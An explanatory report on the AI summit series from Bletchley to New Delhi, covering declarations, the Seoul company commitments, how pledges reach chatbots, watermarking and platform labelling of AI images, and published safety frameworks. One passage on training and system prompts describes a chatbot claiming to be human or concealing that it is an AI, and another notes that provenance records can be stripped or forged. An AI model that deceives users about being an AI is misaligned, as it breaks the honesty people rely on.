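# Whether AI summits change the AI systems that ordinary people use

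## What are the AI summits, and what has each one produced?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence hosted by national governments. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India co-hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in June 2027. Attendees include heads of government, ministers, AI company executives, researchers and campaign groups.

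A summit can produce four kinds of result. Governments endorse a declaration of shared aims, which is not legally binding. Companies sign pledges. Governments set up institutions, such as the AI safety institutes that test advanced models. Governments and companies also announce funded programmes. These results affect chatbot users only when a company changes what it builds or sells.

That company may be a developer, which trains an AI model, or a deployer, which puts a model into a product or service. A bank with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and so is a public body that uses AI to sort benefit claims. OpenAI is both, since it trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT on them. A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty.

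"Frontier AI" is a less stable term. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses it for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and for some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. What counts as frontier therefore shifts as new models are released. The models that worried ministers in 2023 are unremarkable now, and many products run on models that were never at the frontier.

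### Why the host matters

Participants at Bletchley wanted a follow-up every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Seoul summit came about six months after Bletchley. The gap then grew to nine months, then twelve, and then sixteen for Geneva.

Each host starts largely afresh, choosing the title, themes and guest list and leading the drafting. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, opened the second summit by announcing that it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". Months before the Paris summit, French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics. India organised its summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or working groups, and the New Delhi declaration has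 one thematic heading for each chakra.

This power is limited because a host that wants many endorsers has to write something they can all accept. The least demanding text has the most endorsers so far.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the British idea of an AI summit to 2018, before ChatGPT existed. That year, a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain bring countries together on the ethics of AI, with a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The paper also suggests why the idea appealed to Britain, which lacked America's influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight, but could bring countries together.

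By the time the AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the focus had moved from ethics to the dangers of AI. The UK's aim as host was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). All 28 countries at the meeting, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. Russia did not attend. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

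The governments wrote mostly about severe risks: deliberate misuse, loss of human control, attacks on computer systems, and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But they also considered ordinary users from the start, listing housing, employment, education, health and justice as areas where AI was already in use, and naming bias, privacy and deceptive content as problems to address.

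On the second day a smaller group met. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of that session, lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, and leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China. Of everything at Bletchley, this session came closest to dealing with actual products. Governments and companies agreed there that states would test next-generation models before deployment, as Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues recount in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. In the declaration itself, governments gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They did not ask developers to hand anything over, although CSIS says the declaration called on them to submit their models for testing.

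The most durable product of Bletchley was the AI safety institute. Britain and the United States both announced one around the time of the summit. By the following May, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, and the EU had suggested that its new AI Office would do the same job. An international panel of experts, also created at Bletchley, had published an interim scientific report on advanced AI. A year after the summit there were public bodies with staff and a remit, which is more than most diplomatic texts lead to, but this doesn't show whether their tests changed any release.

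### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit was a "mini summit", held partly online on 21 and 22 May 2024. South Korea and Britain wanted to keep up the momentum from Bletchley and add innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. CSIS found some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive.

Governments signed two separate texts in Seoul, so accounts of who signed are often wrong. Both texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries had met with the companies on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer ministerial statement. Singh and colleagues count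 nine countries behind the declaration and list India as a notable omission from Seoul, but the official text lists ten countries, and India signed the ministerial statement. China, which was invited only to the ministers' meeting, is on neither list.

The leaders attached a statement of intent to link the new safety institutes in a network. The ministers went further, planning to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without further protection. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This is the closest any summit text has come to setting a common limit for AI products.

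Companies made their first formal pledges of the summit series in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"). They promised, among other things, to publish how they assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four more companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified the four as the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

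A year after Seoul, the list of companies had grown, but the thresholds had not been set, and the Paris statement contains none. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired it with India. Its aims were broader than those of the Bletchley and Seoul summits: wider access to AI, open models, fair competition, jobs and energy use. In the English text of their statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), governments praised the first two summits for their work on safety, but wrote only "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" about the company pledges.

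Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed. The French presidency lists the same sixty signatories in its *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Other sources give different totals. HRD counted 64 in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, and Climate Action counted 63. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 73, because it includes bodies such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face, and repeats Estonia.

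China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain apparently objected that it contained too little governance, and the United States that it contained too much. A British spokesperson first told Reuters that the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". Singh and colleagues quote a fuller explanation, which was that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about AI and national security. The United States gave no immediate reason. Singh and colleagues infer from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit that it wanted governments to talk about opportunity and thought Europe's heavy regulation was getting in the way of innovation. Vance also spoke of "hand-wringing about safety".

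The Paris summit mostly produced new bodies to gather evidence and spread resources. Nine governments founded a platform and incubator to support public interest AI, meaning AI projects for general benefit, with data, computing power and financing. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory on AI's electricity use, to launch in April 2025. Governments also backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Separately, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a reporting framework in which AI developers describe their safety practices.

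A year later, companies had filed reports under that framework, researchers had evaluated the reports, and work on a second version was under way, according to Brookings's *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The signatories had also reaffirmed a plan for a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and by early 2026 the UN had scheduled its first global forum for July.

### New Delhi, February 2026

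India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series hosted by a country in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Governments met on 19 February 2026, during a five-day event that was far larger than Bletchley's closed sessions. Brookings, whose researchers attended, puts attendance at 300,000, while Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 attendees and more than 300 exhibitors. India wanted to shift discussion from how companies build powerful models to how hospitals, schools, farms and public offices can use them.

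Published totals disagree because the number of endorsers grew for weeks after the summit. On 21 February the Indian government announced 88, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. The latest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has had 92 entries since at least 12 March 2026: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts, including one of the Carnegie India essays, count the organisations twice by giving 92 countries plus the two organisations.

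The United States, China, Russia and Britain are on the list. Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed at Bletchley, are not, and neither is South Africa, which had signed in Paris.

The United States accepted the New Delhi text after rejecting the Paris one, though it still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that Washington accepted the text because India's proposals were voluntary and non-binding, and the wording of the two texts supports this. The word "governance" occurs five times in the Paris statement and never in New Delhi's, while "voluntary" occurs once in the Paris statement and ten times in New Delhi's. India's text also included a phrase about respect for national sovereignty and left out the Paris references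 to human rights and gender equality.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration in 2026 is harder to explain. It had criticized the 2025 Paris statement as vague on global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration does not address global governance and discusses security in AI systems only in general terms, so by those standards Britain had less reason to sign in 2026 than in 2025. Perhaps Britain signed because the text demanded so little and refusing would have offended India for no gain, but that is a guess based on the wording, not a reason British ministers gave.

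The declaration refers to many new tools and papers. They include a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy (the Global AI Impact Commons), a shared store of testing tools and benchmarks (the Trusted AI Commons), a network of scientific institutions, and principles on reskilling and on energy efficiency. The governments "take note of" most of these, which in diplomatic language commits them to very little. The charter is supported by 25 countries and organisations, fewer than the declaration.

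Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The commitments contain two pledges, one on publishing data about how people use AI and the other on testing models across more languages and cultures. These pledges are much closer to users' daily experience than anything in the Seoul commitments.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology in India over two years. The two largest announcements came from Indian conglomerates and cover much longer periods, with Reliance planning to invest $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. The plans are for data centres and other infrastructure, and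 some of the private firms behind them would have invested without any summit. Google's smaller commitments were more like programmes, with $30 million for AI in government and another $30 million for AI in science.

New Delhi's first anniversary is still two months away, so its record is shorter than the others'.

### What happened to "safety"

The summits' agenda changed between Bletchley and New Delhi. Singh and colleagues found 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Their figures match the official texts, but the label needs correcting. The Bletchley figure of 15 includes every use of "safe" or "safety", whatever the sentence is about. The exact phrase "AI safety" is much rarer.

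| Declaration | Count by Singh and colleagues | "Safe" or "safety" in the official text | Exact phrase "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seoul's count rises to 14 if it includes the word "safe" in the declaration's full title and a single "safeguards". References to safety fall after Seoul however they are counted. The apparent drop from Bletchley to Seoul is misleading, because the Seoul leaders' declaration is a little over half as long as Bletchley's, so its references to safety are denser. The count also leaves out the Seoul annex on safety institutes, which has about fifteen more. The exact phrase "AI safety" peaks in Seoul and drops to two uses in Paris, both in one sentence praising the earlier summits.

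A word count is decent evidence of what governments were willing to endorse, and a drop to zero is unlikely to be an accident, since officials argue over single words in these texts. But it is poor evidence of what anyone did afterwards, and it misses changes of vocabulary. Singh and colleagues report that India's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluation. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose, so the name seems to have changed before the final text while the idea stayed. Outside the declaration, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the expert panel that began at Bletchley, presented the panel's latest safety report in New Delhi.

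People who wanted the summits to control dangerous AI still saw a retreat. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that participants had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Some policymakers at the summit described it to her as a natural next step after Paris, where the priority had begun to move from governance to commerce. Even Brookings, which is broadly friendly to India's approach, found it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, took it as a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

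The other reading is that the series at last turned to what most people need from AI. Singh and colleagues argue that spreading AI to people who have not yet benefited from it is a proper basis for international cooperation, and that this should not wait until governments have settled questions of safety. Brookings sees the shift as reflecting a fear, common across much of the world, of being shut out by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. The UN Secretary-General warned in a speech of "a world of AI 'haves' and 'have-nots'". For a farmer whose language a chatbot handles badly, a promise of better testing in that language is worth more than a threshold for biological weapons, which has no bearing on how they use AI. Carnegie India is not neutral, since it was a partner to one of the summit's working groups and contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons. That does not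 make the argument wrong, however, and the Bletchley governments had themselves written about AI in schools, hospitals and courts.

Both readings describe something that happened, but the second doesn't explain why child safety, the first item on Brakel's list, was left out. Child safety matters to families wherever children use chatbots, in rich and poor countries, and not only to people who study frontier AI. A summit devoted to AI's effect on ordinary people had good reason to address it. India's agenda did include widely important issues, especially languages, but it omitted harms to the users it was meant to serve. The declaration with the most signatures doesn't mention those harms either.

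## What has to happen before a pledge changes a product?

Even if the governments at the New Delhi summit had put child safety into their declaration, chatbots would not have changed immediately. A principle reaches users only after a developer has turned it into instructions, trained a model to follow them, tested the result and released it. The deployer must then set up the model without undoing that work. Different people make these decisions, often in different companies, and they can do so without having read a summit text.

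### From a principle to a reply

The table gives the steps in their usual order, though developers go back and forth between training and testing many times.

| Step | Who decides | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | The developer's policy and research staff | A document, which some developers publish |
| Training | The developer's research staff | Training data and scoring instructions, mostly private |
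| Safety tests | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Results, often summarised in a report at launch |
| Release decision | The developer's executives | Internal papers, sometimes a published justification |
| Instructions and settings | The deployer | The deployer's own files, usually private |
| Input and output filters | The developer, the deployer or both | Logs of blocked messages |
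| Monitoring | Whoever holds the logs | Usage logs and complaints |
| Repair after an incident | Whoever controls the faulty part | A change log or incident note, if anyone writes one |

A developer might turn the principle of transparency into a rule that its chatbot must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The rule would go into the developer's behaviour specification, a written description of how its model should act. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one called a constitution. The rule would cover only part of the principle, because transparency could also mean explaining refusals or telling users what happens to their conversations. The developer would have chosen a narrower meaning that it could train and test.

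To train the model, staff collect or generate sample conversations, and people or other AI models score the replies against the specification. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The trained model tends to follow the specification but isn't guaranteed to. For example, if the scorers also reward staying in character, the model may claim to be human when a user gives it a human name.

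Testers measure how strong the tendency is. They might ask the question in five hundred ways and count the denials, but short questions in English reveal little about how the model will behave with a user who is two hours into a conversation in Tamil. If the model fails 2% of the time, an executive has to decide whether that is good enough to launch. The specification won't settle that decision, which may depend on whether a rival is launching the same week.

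The deployer then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally never see. A phone company might write that its assistant is Maya from the support team and must not discuss how it works. That one sentence can undo months of training, even though nobody at the company meant to deceive customers. The deployer also chooses settings, such as which features are on and who may open an account.

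Filters are separate programs that check messages on the way in and replies on the way out. A filter could catch Maya claiming to be human. But companies build filters mainly for dangerous or illegal content, each extra check takes time and costs money, and customers complain when a filter blocks too much.

After launch, a company can find failures by checking logs and user complaints. If it built its product on another developer's model, it often receives the complaints, but only the developer can retrain the model. The company can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon. Retraining takes longer and helps only the products that switch to the new version.

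The Seoul commitments mostly concern testing and release, since signatories mainly promise to assess severe risks and hold back a model that exceeds the limit. In the text the UK government published, they also promise to assign staff and resources to this work and to reward outsiders who find flaws, which helps a little with repair. The commitments barely cover everyday behaviour. Signatories don't have to produce a behaviour specification, and the text mentions "modifying system behaviours" only as a way to limit severe risks. The New Delhi pledges, on usage data and language tests, concern monitoring and testing.

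### Who is in a position to keep the promise

A developer that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, controls every step in the table. If the developer signed in Seoul and its model counts as frontier AI, the commitments apply at every step up to the product people use, at least for severe risks.

Most businesses rent a model instead. Their software sends each request to the developer's servers through a connection called an API. The developer can still filter that traffic, add marks to images, or cut off a business that breaks its terms. The business deploying the model controls the product's name, instructions, interface and customer relationships. In Seoul, developers promised to consider the context of deployment and foreseeable misuse. The businesses renting their models promised nothing, so the pledge applies to them only as far as the developer's contract terms require.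 A few signatories are also deployers. Microsoft, for example, builds products on OpenAI's models, and these plausibly fall under the pledge because the Seoul text refers to "models and systems".

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Meta and Mistral, which both signed the Seoul commitments, have done so. Publication is the last decision that the developer fully controls. The commitments require a signatory to assess severe risks before publication, but they do not bind the people who download the model. Those people can retrain it or leave out the filters, and the developer cannot repair their copies.

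The Seoul text also covers only frontier models and systems. It therefore does not apply to a bank whose chatbot runs on a cheap two-year-old model, both because the bank did not sign it and because the model is too old to count as frontier.

Earlier pledges did not account for these differences either. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies using their public documents. It found that some firms that develop few models had promised to guard model weights, and it recommended that each pledge name the part of the supply chain it is meant for.

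### The promise to mark images and sound

According to the UK government's record of the Seoul pledges, the companies promised to give users some way of telling whether sound, pictures or video were made by AI, which is a change users might notice.

The pledge is weaker than it looks because it appears in an opening paragraph on "current best practices", outside the eight numbered commitments, and the promise of public reporting covers only those eight. A company could report on everything the UK government's text requires without mentioning marks. The text also defines frontier AI as general-purpose, which arguably leaves out specialist image generators. Midjourney, Adobe, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make some of the best-known generators, did not sign in any case.

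The Seoul pledge wasn't new either. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) had already pledged to work towards a technical framework for distinguishing AI-made audio and images from users' own. Meta was promising labels in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so it is hard to credit the summit with the marks that followed.

Companies use two main techniques, and the better-equipped ones combine them. The first is to attach a record to the file. An image file already stores information such as the date and camera separately from the picture itself. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, adds a signed record of where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The signature ties the record to the file, so software can detect later changes to either. The record proves less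 than people tend to assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that it describes a file's history, and that a file with a flawless history can still show something that never happened.

The other technique is a watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound itself that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Google DeepMind's SynthID puts its pattern into the pixels of images and video and into the frequencies of audio. Software can add a watermark to a finished image, or a developer can build it into the generation process. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, so a pattern put in the starting noise carries through to the result.

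A screenshot loses the attached record because it creates a new file that copies only the picture. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), re-encoding and most upload routes also remove the record. Platforms strip such data to save bandwidth and avoid exposing private details. Someone who wants to mislead people can also replace the record with a false one, a weakness that *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes.

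Watermarks last longer. DeepMind researchers reported that one version of SynthID remained detectable in 99.72% of images after the worst alterations they tried, while 0.1% of unmarked images triggered false alarms. The next best method remained detectable in 83.37%. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, points out that this is Google's own test of a version made for partners. Heavy compression and editing still weaken the signal. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends AI editing, which can redraw much of an image, as the stress test for any watermark.

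OpenAI now adds both a record and a watermark to its images, because the record carries more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If the record is lost but a copy exists online, the watermark can help people find it, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026).

Neither technique helps much with an unmarked file, which may be a photograph, the output of a tool that adds no marks, or a file whose marks were removed. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing record would be suspicious only if genuine photographs routinely carried one, but most photographs have no such record.

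### How many generators add marks

Wang and colleagues gave the marking pledge the highest average score of the eight White House pledges, 92.2%. Companies with no audio or image models raised that average considerably because they received full scores despite having nothing to mark. Among the eight companies that did have such models, the average was 83.9%, and Apple scored zero. Wang and colleagues scored what companies had published by the end of 2024 and did not check any images.

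Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, generated at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems, read the companies' documentation, and ran every detector they could find. Nineteen systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Only nine added a visible mark, and five of the nine let users remove it by ticking a box or paying.

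Developers running their own image tools were much more likely to add machine-readable marks. Eight of ten did, compared with eleven of the other forty systems, which ran mostly on other companies' models. The lowest rate was one in five, both for systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for anyone to use, and for apps that ran other companies' models under their own brand. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used watermarking software with their own models, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find the watermark in many of the products that others had built on those models. When a separate program adds the mark after the image is finished, whoever runs the model can leave that program out.

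That survey is more than a year old, and the largest developers have since done more to mark their output. OpenAI applies both of its marks to images made through its API as well as in ChatGPT, so a small company using the model gets them automatically. Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) and found machine-readable marks in 15. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. The rise from 38% to 88% overstates the change, because the earlier survey covered fifty tools, many of them obscure phone apps.

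Law may explain some of the change. In August 2026 the EU and California began to require marks on AI-generated content or tools to detect it, though the EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Text is the clearest case for this explanation. The Seoul pledge left it out, and OpenAI built a text watermark but decided not to use it, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, and its *Advancing content provenance* gives compliance with the EU's AI Act as the reason.

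### Why a platform has to show a label

A person scrolling through videos cannot see a watermark and has no easy way to read an attached record. Since 6 October 2026, anyone who signs in has been able to check for marks with Google's SynthID Detector, though it recognises those from only four companies' tools. But few people will check something they have no reason to doubt. Rijo reports that Google counts about a million checks a day across its products. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, which would take about 270 years to check once each at that rate.

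Other companies often offer no public detector, or an imperfect one. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, covered thirteen large providers in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

The Seoul promise was that users should be able to understand what they are looking at. Keeping it therefore depends on the platform where they see the content, which has to read the mark and then display a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the Content Credentials work, said in Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* that many platforms read the records for internal purposes without showing users anything.

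No summit pledge clearly requires platforms to display labels on AI-generated content. TikTok and Pinterest did not sign in Seoul. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, did sign, but as makers of frontier AI. Google therefore did not promise to label YouTube clips made with someone else's generator.

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Google's and Meta's platforms regularly failed to label content made with their own companies' tools. The platforms labelled more posts in the next two audits.

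| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The March figures come from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The September figures come from the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded from a single account. Instagram's jump is so large that Meta probably improved something, but the tests used different tools, and 17 files are too few to measure the improvement.

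The marks alone did not determine which files got a label. In September the platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini, which carried an attached record, SynthID and a visible watermark. OpenAI's files also carried a record and SynthID, but the platforms labelled only four of the seven uploads. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files. YouTube missed the OpenAI video, although it had labelled every OpenAI item in March, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

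Meta's products can differ widely from what its documents suggest. Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for provenance, and it sits on the steering committee of C2PA. But in March 2026 Indicator found that Meta's own generator did not seem to be adding any Content Credentials. Meta has said that it also uses an invisible watermark, but it had not released a detector when Rijsbosch and colleagues did their survey, so outsiders could not check the claim.

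### Multiplying the losses

Losses at each stage compound. Suppose, for illustration, that generators mark 90% of AI-made items, that 50% of those marks survive upload, and that platforms display a label for 40% of the items that keep their marks. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, so 18% of AI-made items reach users with a label.

Some of the stages have been measured. In the September test, 15 of 17 files (88%) had a machine-readable mark. No one has published a general survival rate for marks after posting. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports SynthID in 13 of 18 OpenAI images posted on X on 25 April 2026. This shows that watermarks can survive on X, but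 it is weak evidence of how often they do, because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark and the other five images may never have had one.

The missing rate matters less than it would seem from the simple sum, because a platform can read a record when the file arrives, apply a label and then strip the record. The loss matters later, when somebody downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere. For a first upload, survival and display can therefore be measured together, as the share of marked uploads that end up with a label. Excluding the Luma files, that share was 34 of 52, or 65%.

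Multiplying 88% by 65% gives 58%. Platforms actually labelled slightly more, 36 of 59 uploads (61%), because they also labelled two of the Luma uploads. Some labels appear only in the post's description, a click or two away. In a larger sample of real posts, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, as were all of those on TikTok and X. If those shares also held for the September uploads, about half of the uploads had a label that a user would see while scrolling.

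That share applies to popular tools and untouched files. If we replace the 88% with the 38% from the 2025 survey of fifty generators, the share falls to about 20%. This is probably too low for today, because the survey predates the new laws and gives a little-known app the same weight as ChatGPT.

Neither estimate allows for people who hide what they are doing. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected posts by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 400 of them by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning AI-made or manipulated images and videos that a viewer could take for genuine. Fourteen of the 43, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in their study, including some they found through AI-related search words, had a median of 160,000 views.

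## Have companies kept the promises they made in Seoul?

The eight numbered Seoul commitments are about severe risks, unlike the pledge to mark images. Companies mostly take severe risks to mean AI that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that automates AI research. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published the safety framework they promised. Only six of the twelve frameworks contained both the thresholds and the stopping rules that the Seoul text calls for, and four of the six companies that published them have since weakened their promise to stop. It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

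### The eight commitments

A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. The company picks a threshold, describes how it will test whether a model has reached it, and lists the protections it will add if one has. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that would give a novice real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. According to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

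The Seoul signatories made eight commitments and promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit. The table paraphrases the commitments from the UK government's published text.

| Commitment | What the company promised | Can outsiders check it? | Where the company has discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and across the model's life | Partly, from reports at launch | Assesses before and during training only "as appropriate" |
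| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and watch how close its models come | The thresholds yes, the watching rarely | Chooses its own thresholds |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Yes | No minimum standard of protection |
| IV | Set out what it will do at a threshold, and stop if it cannot keep the risk below it | The procedure yes, the decisions rarely | Judges for itself how much risk remains |
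| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Hardly | No amount or measure |
| VI | Adhere to I–V and assign staff and resources | Only what it discloses | Decides what is "sufficient" |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out I–VI | Yes | May withhold risky or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments | Yes | "If at all" |

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. It lets a company decide whether to assess a model during training, consider outside test results, consult its home government on the thresholds, and give that government details the public doesn't get. Commitment VIII is weaker still, since a company could meet it by stating that it involves no outsiders.

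The companies' firmest promise, at the end of commitment IV, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. That ought to rule out the vaguest thresholds, but the governments appointed nobody to check for breaches.

Companies also kept the right to change how they meet the eight commitments. Because the science is still developing, their "approaches" "may evolve", as long as they publish the change and their reasons. This clause seemed routine in 2024 but became important in 2026, when companies began to withdraw the firmest promise on the list.

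### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed safety policies before they signed in Seoul. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, eight months before the summit. The summit therefore cannot be credited with these three policies, which are the best known and served as models for many of the others.

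METR's March 2025 edition, from a few weeks after the Paris deadline, listed twelve published frameworks. Nine were new, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. At least one of these was unfinished, as xAI had only a draft and released its final version in August 2025.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the original sixteen signatories, reported on 19 February that most of them had fallen short on at least one component of what they had promised. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, as well as Meta and xAI, which had published something but still fell short.

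METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still has the same twelve companies. Six signatories have no framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.ai, appeared on the official list only three days before the deadline for publishing one. IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

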